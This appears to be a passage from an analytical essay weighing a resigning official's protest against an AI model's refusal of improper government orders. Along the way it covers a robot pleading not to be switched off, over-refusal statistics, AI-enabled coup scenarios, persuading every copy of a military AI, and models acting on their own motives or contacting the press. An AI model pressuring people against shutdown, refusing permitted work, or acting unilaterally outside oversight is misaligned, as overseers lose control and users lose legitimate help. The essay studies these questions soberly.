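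This experiment is closer than most to how the public learns about a resignation, because people saw the news as headlines and could ignore the rest. The result is encouraging for objectors whose reasons reach the public only in a sentence or two, but the headlines were about a scandal, and the experiment did not isolate the effect of any one person's objection.

### A named person

An accusation can hurt a politician even when no accuser is identified. In *Says Who?* (2015), a survey experiment in Colombia, corruption accusations from the leading national newspaper reduced support for political candidates. But in ten Latin American cities, people found corruption reports on social media less credible than reports from newspapers or state auditors, and anonymity lowered their credibility further. A named accuser may therefore matter less when the accusation comes from a reputable institution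 than when it comes from a stranger online.

The best-known evidence that people respond to individuals comes from research on charitable giving. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) paid 121 people sitting alone in a Pennsylvania student centre five dollars each for an unrelated survey, then gave each person a letter inviting a donation to Save the Children. Some letters had a picture and description of one hungry girl, while others had statistics about hunger in Africa. People gave an average of $2.83 after reading about the girl and $1.17 after reading the statistics. This is called the identifiable victim effect.

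Half the participants had first read a short explanation of the effect. Reading it lowered donations to the girl to $1.36 but hardly changed donations to the statistical victims, which were $1.26.

Later research has found much weaker evidence for the effect. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, repeated the study and found no effect. According to FORRT's online atlas of replications (*Sympathy and callousness*), identification explained between 0 and 0.3 per cent of the variation in their results, compared with 6 per cent in the original experiment. Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, repeated a related experiment with 2,003 Americans and found no evidence that people were more willing to help one identified victim than one unidentified victim (FORRT, *The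 "identified victim" effect*).

A meta-analysis combining 41 studies had already found only a small average effect, with a correlation of 0.05, or about 0.25 per cent of the variation. The failed replication of the Pennsylvania study does not quite rule out an effect that small, but it does rule out one close to the size of the original.

The identifiable victim effect also concerns sympathy for victims, whereas a resigning official needs to be believed. Someone who sees the girl's picture has no reason to doubt that she is hungry, but a newspaper reader has to decide whether an attorney general is right. The effect is most reliable for a photographed child who bears little responsibility for being poor, while a resigning official is an adult who chose to give up the job. A single victim generally brings in more donations than statistics do, but studies of support for public policies have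 found the opposite.

In related earlier work, Small and Loewenstein found that people are angrier at an identified wrongdoer than at an unidentified one. This result may be more relevant, because a president accused of giving an improper order is already identified, whether the accuser is an official or a machine.

### Robots that protest

In *Actions Speak Louder Than Looks*, Briggs, Gessell and colleagues (2014) had participants work with a robot that protested aloud against a command. The robot was either a small humanoid or one that didn't look human. Its appearance made no significant difference to how people behaved or how much capacity for action and choice they attributed to it. These were initial results from a small experiment, which could easily have missed a real difference. In a follow-up, *When Robots Object*, Briggs, McConnell and Scheutz report evidence that a protest doesn't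 have to be spoken to have an effect.

In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?*, Horstmann and colleagues tested a robot that objected on its own behalf. At the University of Duisburg-Essen in Germany, 85 people, nearly all of them students, spent about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot. They planned a week's activities with it and answered questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. A researcher in another room secretly controlled the robot.

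At the end, a voice over the loudspeaker told participants that they could switch the robot off if they liked. For 43 of them, the robot responded, "No! Please do not switch me off!" and said it was scared. Thirteen of them left it on, compared with one of the 42 whose robot stayed silent. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but with so few people the true gap could be from about 13 to 42 percentage points. Making the robot chatty and personal beforehand had no significant effect on whether people switched it off.

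Some participants said they felt sorry for the robot or did not want to act against its will. Others were curious about what it would do next, worried about pressing the wrong button, or said they had been given a choice. Thirty of the 43 switched it off despite its plea, even though they had nothing to lose by leaving it on. A president who badly wants an order carried out has a much stronger reason to ignore an objection than they did.

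The robot expressed fear rather than disapproval of an order, so its plea tested people's compassion more than its ability to persuade them. A researcher quoted in Popular Science's *Researchers tortured robots to test the limits of human empathy* said people feel guiltier about mistreating a robot that can "pretend to experience emotional distress". Pretended distress may therefore be enough to change how people treat a machine.

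### Language models that refuse

Users dislike being refused, although an explanation helps. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) analyzed 3,840 ratings to compare how people reacted to different responses from language models. A direct refusal made people less satisfied and more frustrated than full compliance did. Refusals with an explanation did better on every measure, and the largest improvement reduced the penalty from 2.63 points to 1.10. People still rated explained refusals well below compliance.

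Newer models usually give a moral reason for refusing. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) classified models' refusals and found that 70 per cent gave an ethical reason, 6 per cent cited policy, 1 per cent said the model lacked the ability and 23 per cent gave no reason. Claude Opus 4.6 gave ethical reasons in 92 per cent of its refusals, while the older GPT-4o gave none in 92 per cent of its refusals. The models rarely apologised or otherwise softened their refusals, and typically criticised the user's request. Language models can therefore put reasons on record, but someone who made an innocent request may find those reasons insulting.

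*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) varies how often a system refuses and whether it explains itself. It proposes that users may see an occasional refusal as caution but repeated refusals as incompetence. It also examines whether refusing makes a system's other answers seem more accurate. A cautious refusal is not necessarily a principled one, since a system may hold back only because it is unsure of the facts.

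*Blind Refusal* (Pattison, 2026) gives good reason to doubt that models refuse on sound moral grounds. The study gave 18 model configurations requests for help getting around rules. Some of the rules were absurd or deeply unjust, and others came from an illegitimate authority or had a justified exception. In 57.5 per cent of cases, the models engaged with the reason for breaking the rule but refused to help anyway. The cases were artificial and involved users who wanted to break rules, not officials giving improper orders, and another language model classified the answers. But if a model refuses in much the same way whether or not a rule is legitimate, its refusal is poor evidence that the rule is legitimate.

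### What a direct comparison would need

The robot and chatbot experiments mostly measured how the person giving the instruction or making the request reacted. That person is in the position of Nixon or Haig. The public and Congress learn about a refusal afterwards, from a news report, and may hear the government's explanation first. The experiments on generals and whistleblowers did put people in the position of news readers, but they read short texts supplied by researchers, and nobody in those texts resigned because of an order.

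No published experiment appears to directly compare a resigning official with a refusing AI. Such an experiment could give every participant a news report about the same order and the same stated reasons for objecting to it, but vary details such as whether the objector is an official or an AI.

| What varies | Versions of the report |
|---|---|
| Objector | A named official with a photograph, an unnamed official, or an AI model |
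| Cost | Nothing, or a serious loss: the official's job, or the AI company's contract |
| Error record | Objects to 2 per cent of proper orders, or to 10 per cent |

A control group would read about the order without any objection. All the other reports would state that the objector refuses 30 per cent of wrongful orders. With the numbers used earlier for an imaginary official, a careful reader who starts out thinking there is a 20 per cent chance that the order is wrongful should finish at 79 per cent if the objector rarely refuses proper orders, and at 43 per cent if it refuses them more often, whether the objector is an official or an AI. If readers believe the named official more than the AI even when their error records match, they are responding to something about a person other than the error record.

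Researchers would have to assign the objector's error record themselves, because people already have opinions about AI. Clemm von Hohenberg and Guess make the same point about news outlets in *When Do Sources Persuade?*. Most research, they argue, takes a source's credibility as given, which makes its effect hard to isolate. Personal sacrifice is harder to match, because the model loses nothing when its developer loses a contract. Adding a version in which a named chief executive refuses and the company bears the loss would help separate the effect of a human objector from the effect of personal sacrifice.

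The wording of the questions also matters. Barari and colleagues (2025) asked Republican primary voters about one of Trump's indictments in two ways. Asking how it had changed their support suggested that it helped him, while asking how they would have voted without it suggested that it lowered his support by 1.6 percentage points. Researchers should therefore ask participants how likely it is that the order was wrongful and compare the groups' answers, instead of asking whether the refusal changed their minds.

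After the first answer, half the participants could read a government reply calling the official a partisan or the AI faulty, then answer again. Participants could also choose whether to send a real message to their representative in Congress, which would be closer to the telegrams of 1973 than another survey question would. A separate group of legislative staff could say whether they would recommend a hearing.

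Researchers would need about 1,560 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a five-point difference between the named official and the AI. Testing whether personal sacrifice matters five points more for the official than for the AI would take about 12,500 people, slightly more than the number of interviews Golby and colleagues conducted.

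## Which parts of the mechanism need a person

Governments will not wait for that experiment before they give officials' work to AI. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans*, responded to reports that Elon Musk's cost-cutting team in the Trump administration wanted to replace federal staff with machines. They argue that a president's order often has no real effect until civil servants change what they do, and that this happens slowly because there are so many of them and they have served for so long. Replacing tens of thousands of people is much harder than swapping one AI system for another or editing its rules would be. A single instruction from a president could then change whom an immigration agency detains. They grant that the same speed could help a new government do what its voters elected it to do.

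*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, raises the same concern as the "many hands" passage in Anthropic's constitution. It adds that developers could make a government's AI workforce loyal to a single person. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that a government today is limited in how much it can harm the population its security forces come from, because those forces may turn on it or stand aside while others do.

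In one of Forethought's scenarios, a popular president puts AI systems throughout the executive branch and demands that they put his directives first, with only minimal legal checks. Officials resign and the press protests, but he goes ahead and the courts let him. The scenario assumes AI far more capable than the systems of 2025. It suggests that resignations would matter most while the systems are being installed, because that step still takes people's cooperation and officials can obstruct it. Once the systems have replaced those officials, any refusal has to come from the AI or from the few people who still work with it.

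### Sacrifice and the error record

An AI model that refuses an order loses no salary, pension or chance of a later post. Those losses matter for an official because they keep false alarms rare, and other evidence that false alarms are rare would serve the same purpose. A smoke alarm faces no penalty for a false alarm, yet people leave the building when it goes off if it has usually been right, and ignore it if it often goes off when there is no fire.

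In the earlier example, an observer thought there was a 20 per cent chance that an order was wrongful, and one official's resignation raised this to 79 per cent. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an AI receives the order instead, and that it refuses 90 per cent of wrongful orders of this kind and 20 per cent of proper ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.90 divided by 0.20, or 4.5, so a refusal raises the observer's estimate to about 53 per cent. The AI's refusal is less convincing than the official's resignation because the AI refuses three times as many wrongful orders as the official would, but ten times as many proper ones.

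| Illustrative case | Likelihood ratio | Belief that the order is wrongful |
|---|---|---|
| AI refuses 90% of wrongful orders and 20% of proper ones | 4.5 | 53% |
| The same, but 10% of proper ones | 9 | 69% |
| The same, but 6% of proper ones | 15 | 79% |
| The same, but 2% of proper ones | 45 | 92% |
| AI refuses every wrongful order and 20% of proper ones | 5 | 56% |
| Two different models like the first, erring independently | 20.25 | 84% |
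| Two, where the second repeats half of the first's false refusals | 8.1 | 67% |
| A thousand copies of the first model, all answering alike | 4.5 | 53% |

A developer who wants refusals to persuade outsiders should therefore focus on reducing false refusals. Halving their rate from 20 to 10 per cent raises the observer's belief that the order was wrongful by 16 percentage points, whereas training the AI to catch every wrongful order raises it by about three.

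An AI's compliance would also be stronger evidence than an official's. If the first AI in the table carries out the order, the observer's belief should fall from 20 per cent to about 3 per cent, compared with 15 per cent when the official in the earlier example does not resign. A government could exploit this by trying different wordings until the AI accepted one, then announcing that the AI had raised no objection.

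No official faces hundreds of disputed orders, so nobody can measure an official's error rate, but testers can give a model hundreds of such orders in an afternoon. If the model carried out about 150 proper orders without refusing any, the testers could be 95 per cent confident that it refuses fewer than 2 per cent of proper orders, provided the test orders resembled real ones.

*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) discusses a test in which most models refused more than 90 per cent of requests that were overtly unlawful under the laws of war, and the best refused over 98 per cent. It calls this ability fragile, because it may not survive long conversations or deliberate attempts to defeat it. These figures also give only the numerator of the likelihood ratio, and an observer still needs to know how often the same models refuse lawful military requests. And a president's improper order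 is unlikely to be overtly unlawful. Bush's surveillance programme, for example, came with legal memoranda.

Testers also have to decide which orders are wrongful. In one case in Pattison's study, a new law treats leaving water in the desert for refugees as aiding illegal entry, and a volunteer who does this asks how to disable a truck's tracking device. The model refused. Pattison treats the law as having lost its moral authority, but a legislator who voted for it would score that refusal as correct. The same dispute would arise over an error record for presidential orders, so the record would persuade more people if both parties had agreed on the test cases beforehand.

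### A thousand copies

If a thousand civil servants refuse an order, some of them have probably thought about it separately. Refusals from a thousand copies of one model add almost no evidence beyond the first that the order is improper, because whatever makes one copy misread a proper order will usually make the others misread it too.

Models from different companies provide better evidence, but their errors overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. Some of the overlap may come from plausible wrong answers that would also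 mislead people.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Those figures overstate how similarly the models reason, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. Neither study tested refusals, but together they are a good reason not to multiply two models' likelihood ratios as if the models had decided independently.

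Copies of an AI are also easier to defeat because they are all the same. Forethought warns that military leaders could use AI to write justifications that persuade military AI systems to support them. A justification that works on one copy will probably work on all of them, whereas Trump would have had to persuade his division heads one by one in January 2021. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several providers, but this would help less than it seems if the providers' models share blind spots.

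Investigators who still have the model and the instruction can change one fact at a time, such as the prosecutor's conduct or the president's party, and see when the model stops refusing. They cannot run this test on an official, so nobody can find out whether Richardson would have fired a special prosecutor who really had behaved improperly.

### Who releases the reasons

Danielle Sassoon put her reasons in a letter that other people could pass on. Language models also usually give reasons when they refuse, and can write them at any length, but when a model refuses an agency's order, its reasons stay in the agency's records unless someone releases them.

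*Whistleblowing and the machine* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure for reports made by AI systems. A report would count as protected whistleblowing only if it went through an authorised channel, contained a serious allegation and was consistent with reliable evidence such as logs. It would normally go first to an internal compliance office, but could go to an independent auditor or a regulator if that office failed to act or the matter was urgent. The procedure would also give the reporter a pseudonym. A pseudonym protects a human employee from dismissal, but the company that built an AI could retrain every copy without knowing which one made the report.

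Slavkovik and colleagues' procedure covers reports about the company that built the AI. They treat a report about the AI's user as a breach of confidentiality that needs separate justification. An official who gives the AI an improper order is a user, so governments would have to write their own rules for that case. In Washington, a report might go first to an inspector general and then to a congressional committee. Slavkovik and colleagues also leave open whether European whistleblower law protects engineers who build a reporting system, and who is liable when the system makes a false report.

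### What reporters need

A reporter can ask an official when the order came, who else knew and whether anyone had offered a compromise. The best details of the October 1973 resignations came from answers to such questions, including Ruckelshaus's offer to put off his resignation for a week. These details make the event a story about someone who could have acted differently.

A reporter can also give the disputed order to a public version of the model and print the result, which readers could check for themselves. This would demonstrate how the public version responds, but it would not establish what happened inside the agency, which might use a different version. The public version would also have no record of the original conversation unless someone supplied a copy.

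Reporters can still find a choice to write about, because people decide how readily a government's AI will refuse. *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported on documents about one such decision. The technical setting became news because someone at the Pentagon had apparently asked for it.

### Oaths, pledges and logs

Congress can put a person under oath and ask follow-up questions. Courts rely on such questioning so heavily that they generally exclude statements made outside the courtroom, where nobody could cross-examine the speaker. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts rules for US federal trials, points out that an AI cannot be cross-examined.

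The committee has drafted Rule 707 for AI output that would count as expert opinion if a person gave it. Whoever offers the output would ordinarily have to bring an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional cases, validation tests and objective studies that show a low error rate might be enough. Judges would consider whether independent evaluators had examined the system, whether anyone could reproduce the output, and whether the tests resembled the case. A certificate that a log is genuine would not establish that the AI was right.

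This is close to the error record that an observer would want, but courts will not have the rule soon. In May 2026 the committee decided to study the draft further. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put the earliest date for any version more than three years away. The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether courts need the rule at all, according to *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, a set of proposals from Lawyers for Civil Justice.

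The instruction recorded in a log may be more valuable than the refusal. In 2021 investigators had to rely on Richard Donoghue's notes of his call with Trump, but a log would preserve the order word for word. A lawyer using the log would have to show that it was genuine, but not that the AI's judgement was reliable. A judge or senator could then decide whether the order was improper without giving the refusal any weight.

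A log contains only what somebody typed, though, so it would not have recorded Haig's telephone calls or the argument in the Oval Office. Someone who knows how the agency keeps its records would also have to vouch that nobody had altered the log.

A pledge like Richardson's also has to come from a person. A model's promise would be worthless, because its developer can retrain it and the agency can replace it. But the head of an agency could promise a congressional committee that its AI systems will refuse certain orders and that nobody will change this without telling Congress. If the agency broke the promise, Congress would have a grievance like the one it had in 1973 and could summon the person who made the promise.

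### Deterrence without a face

An AI that reliably refuses certain orders could restrain a president before anyone outside the government hears about it. In January 2021 Trump had to judge whether Donoghue and his colleagues would really resign. A president's staff could test a model to find out whether it would refuse.

The chance that a threat is real, *q* in the earlier formula, is then close to 1. The president gives way if the damage, *L*, is greater than the order's value after the refusal, *b*. But a model's refusal leaves no office vacant, so *L* is close to zero unless outsiders notice the government replacing the model. And *b* hardly falls unless the replacement is slow.

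Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an order is worth 10 today. If the government can change models overnight and in secret, *b* might be 9 and *L* zero, and the refusal deters nobody. If the change takes six months and the order concerns next week's vote in Congress, *b* is zero and the president gains nothing by going ahead. If the change takes a week but the law requires the agency to report it to Congress, *b* might be 8 and *L* might be 12, so the president is better off dropping the plan.

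All this applies only to work that people cannot easily do themselves. Jeffrey Clark did not need an AI to write his letter to Georgia, but no president could find enough officials to read and summarise the messages of an entire country.

The Pentagon's break with Anthropic gives some idea of how long it takes to replace a model. Hegseth allowed up to six months for a move to what he called "a better and more patriotic service", according to ASIS's *Legal Report*. OpenAI quickly reached a deal with the Pentagon, but Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported in June that the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems. The AI commentator thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic and the Department of War*, claimed that one of those systems, Palantir's Maven, relied exclusively on Claude and could not function without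 it.

This dependence did little to obstruct the Pentagon. Hegseth required Anthropic to keep providing its services during the changeover, and Amodei had already offered to help with it, so the Pentagon could keep using the old model for every task the model would perform.

A reputation for refusing also gives a government a reason to buy a more obedient model. A critic might see the request that Udinmwen reported in this way, but it may have been innocent, because commercial models refuse a good deal of ordinary government work. Still, a buyer who asks only for fewer refusals may also lose the ones that would have stopped an improper order. A better specification would set separate refusal targets for proper and improper requests.

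### People who could stand in for the AI

Amodei was the identifiable person behind Anthropic's refusal. He signed the statement, and reporters could question him about it. The publicity evidently annoyed the Pentagon. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, Judge Lin said that the Pentagon's own records tied the designation to the company's "hostile manner through the press".

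A company can also go to court over its own losses, which a model cannot do. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation but promised to move quickly because Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). But Amodei was defending two contract terms, and he could not have testified about a particular order because Anthropic cannot see what the Pentagon asks Claude to do.

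The developer's employees have the same problem. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, a former employee describes researching technology companies' work for the Department of Homeland Security in January 2026 and being surprised to learn of Google's contracts. Google had already ignored a large petition on the issue. The former employee warns that readers cannot verify the essay's descriptions of private conversations. An employee who gives up a job at an AI laboratory can send a credible signal about the laboratory, but the resignation is weak evidence about an order the employee never saw.

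The official who types the instruction is a much better witness. In a large agency, this will often be a subordinate passing on a superior's order. That person knows who gave the order, what reasons the superior offered and what happened after the AI refused. They can testify, resign or take the record to an inspector general. The refusal might also help an uneasy junior official decide whether to act, since it gives them a second opinion in writing.

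If the official from the earlier example resigned and the AI with a ratio of 4.5 also refused, the combined ratio would be 67.5, and the observer's belief would rise from 20 to 94 per cent. This assumes that the two decided independently. An official who resigned because the AI's refusal was persuasive would add less evidence, but still some, because they gave up their job.

There is no such witness if the president or a loyal aide gives the instruction directly, which is what Forethought fears, as do Schneier and Sanders. An agency could guarantee a witness by requiring a career official to countersign certain instructions to its AI systems. The law would have to require the countersignature, which it did not do for Ashcroft's certification in 2004.

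### Faults and the vendor's politics

The personal attacks that officials face when they resign would not work on a model, because nobody could plausibly accuse it of wanting a book deal or a Senate seat.

A spokesman can instead call the refusal a malfunction, and will often be right, as the trouble at the CDC showed. He can also blame the vendor, who then faces the charge of ambition. The Trump administration called Anthropic a liberal-leaning company trying to dictate military policy, according to AM 590 The Answer's *Appeals court rebuffs Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*. Axios reported the Pentagon's argument that the company might withdraw its technology at any time because of its "ideological" views.

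Outsiders could test a model for its vendor's supposed politics by giving it identical orders from a Democratic and a Republican president and publishing the refusal rates before any dispute arose. Sassoon had only her conservative credentials to show that her refusal wasn't partisan. Equal refusal rates would not stop a spokesman from calling the model woke, but a judge or an undecided senator could check that claim against them.

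### Whether an AI should go public

Some officials object to any AI that can refuse the government. Jeremy Lewin of the State Department wrote that technology deeply embedded in the military must be under the "exclusive control" of elected or appointed leaders (quoted by thezvi in *Anthropic and the DoW*). A Pentagon official told reporters that "legality is the Pentagon's responsibility as the end user" (Free Malaysia Today, *Anthropic says won’t give US military unconditional AI use*, 2026). Forethought, by contrast, wants autonomous weapons to refuse some orders to prevent coups, even when a commander insists that the orders are legal, though it expects people to be reluctant to trust AI with such judgements.

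Forethought's position is closer to the existing rule for soldiers, who must refuse clearly illegal orders under the Pentagon's manual. If a machine takes over a soldier's job without that duty, the commander gains a power that no commander has now. An elected president has a strong claim to obedience in policy disputes, but not when ordering something clearly illegal.

Publicity, by contrast, is not essential to a refusal. A soldier can refuse to fire on a crowd without telling the press, and there are stronger reasons to keep an AI from going public. A single model might work in dozens of agencies, so one mistake could produce accusations against officials across the government at once. Someone could also forge an order to provoke an accusation, which is why Slavkovik and colleagues want safeguards against false reports and deliberate manipulation.

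The model's own motives may also be bad. In summer 2026, Anthropic (2026) ran simulations with models from six developers to look for cases where a model does something harmful because a user asks, or pursues motives of its own. Allowing models to contact the press might help when a user asks for something harmful, but it would be dangerous when a model is pursuing its own motives. Voters could not remove a model that misused the permission.

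An AI could instead decline, tell the user it declined, and leave a record that the agency cannot delete. An inspector general or a congressional committee could read the record, and people would decide whether to publish it. The complaint about Trump's 2019 phone call took a similar route, through an inspector general to Congress.

This arrangement fails if the president controls everyone who can open the record. In 2025, Democrats had no majority in either chamber, so they could not have compelled the Justice Department to hand over a log.
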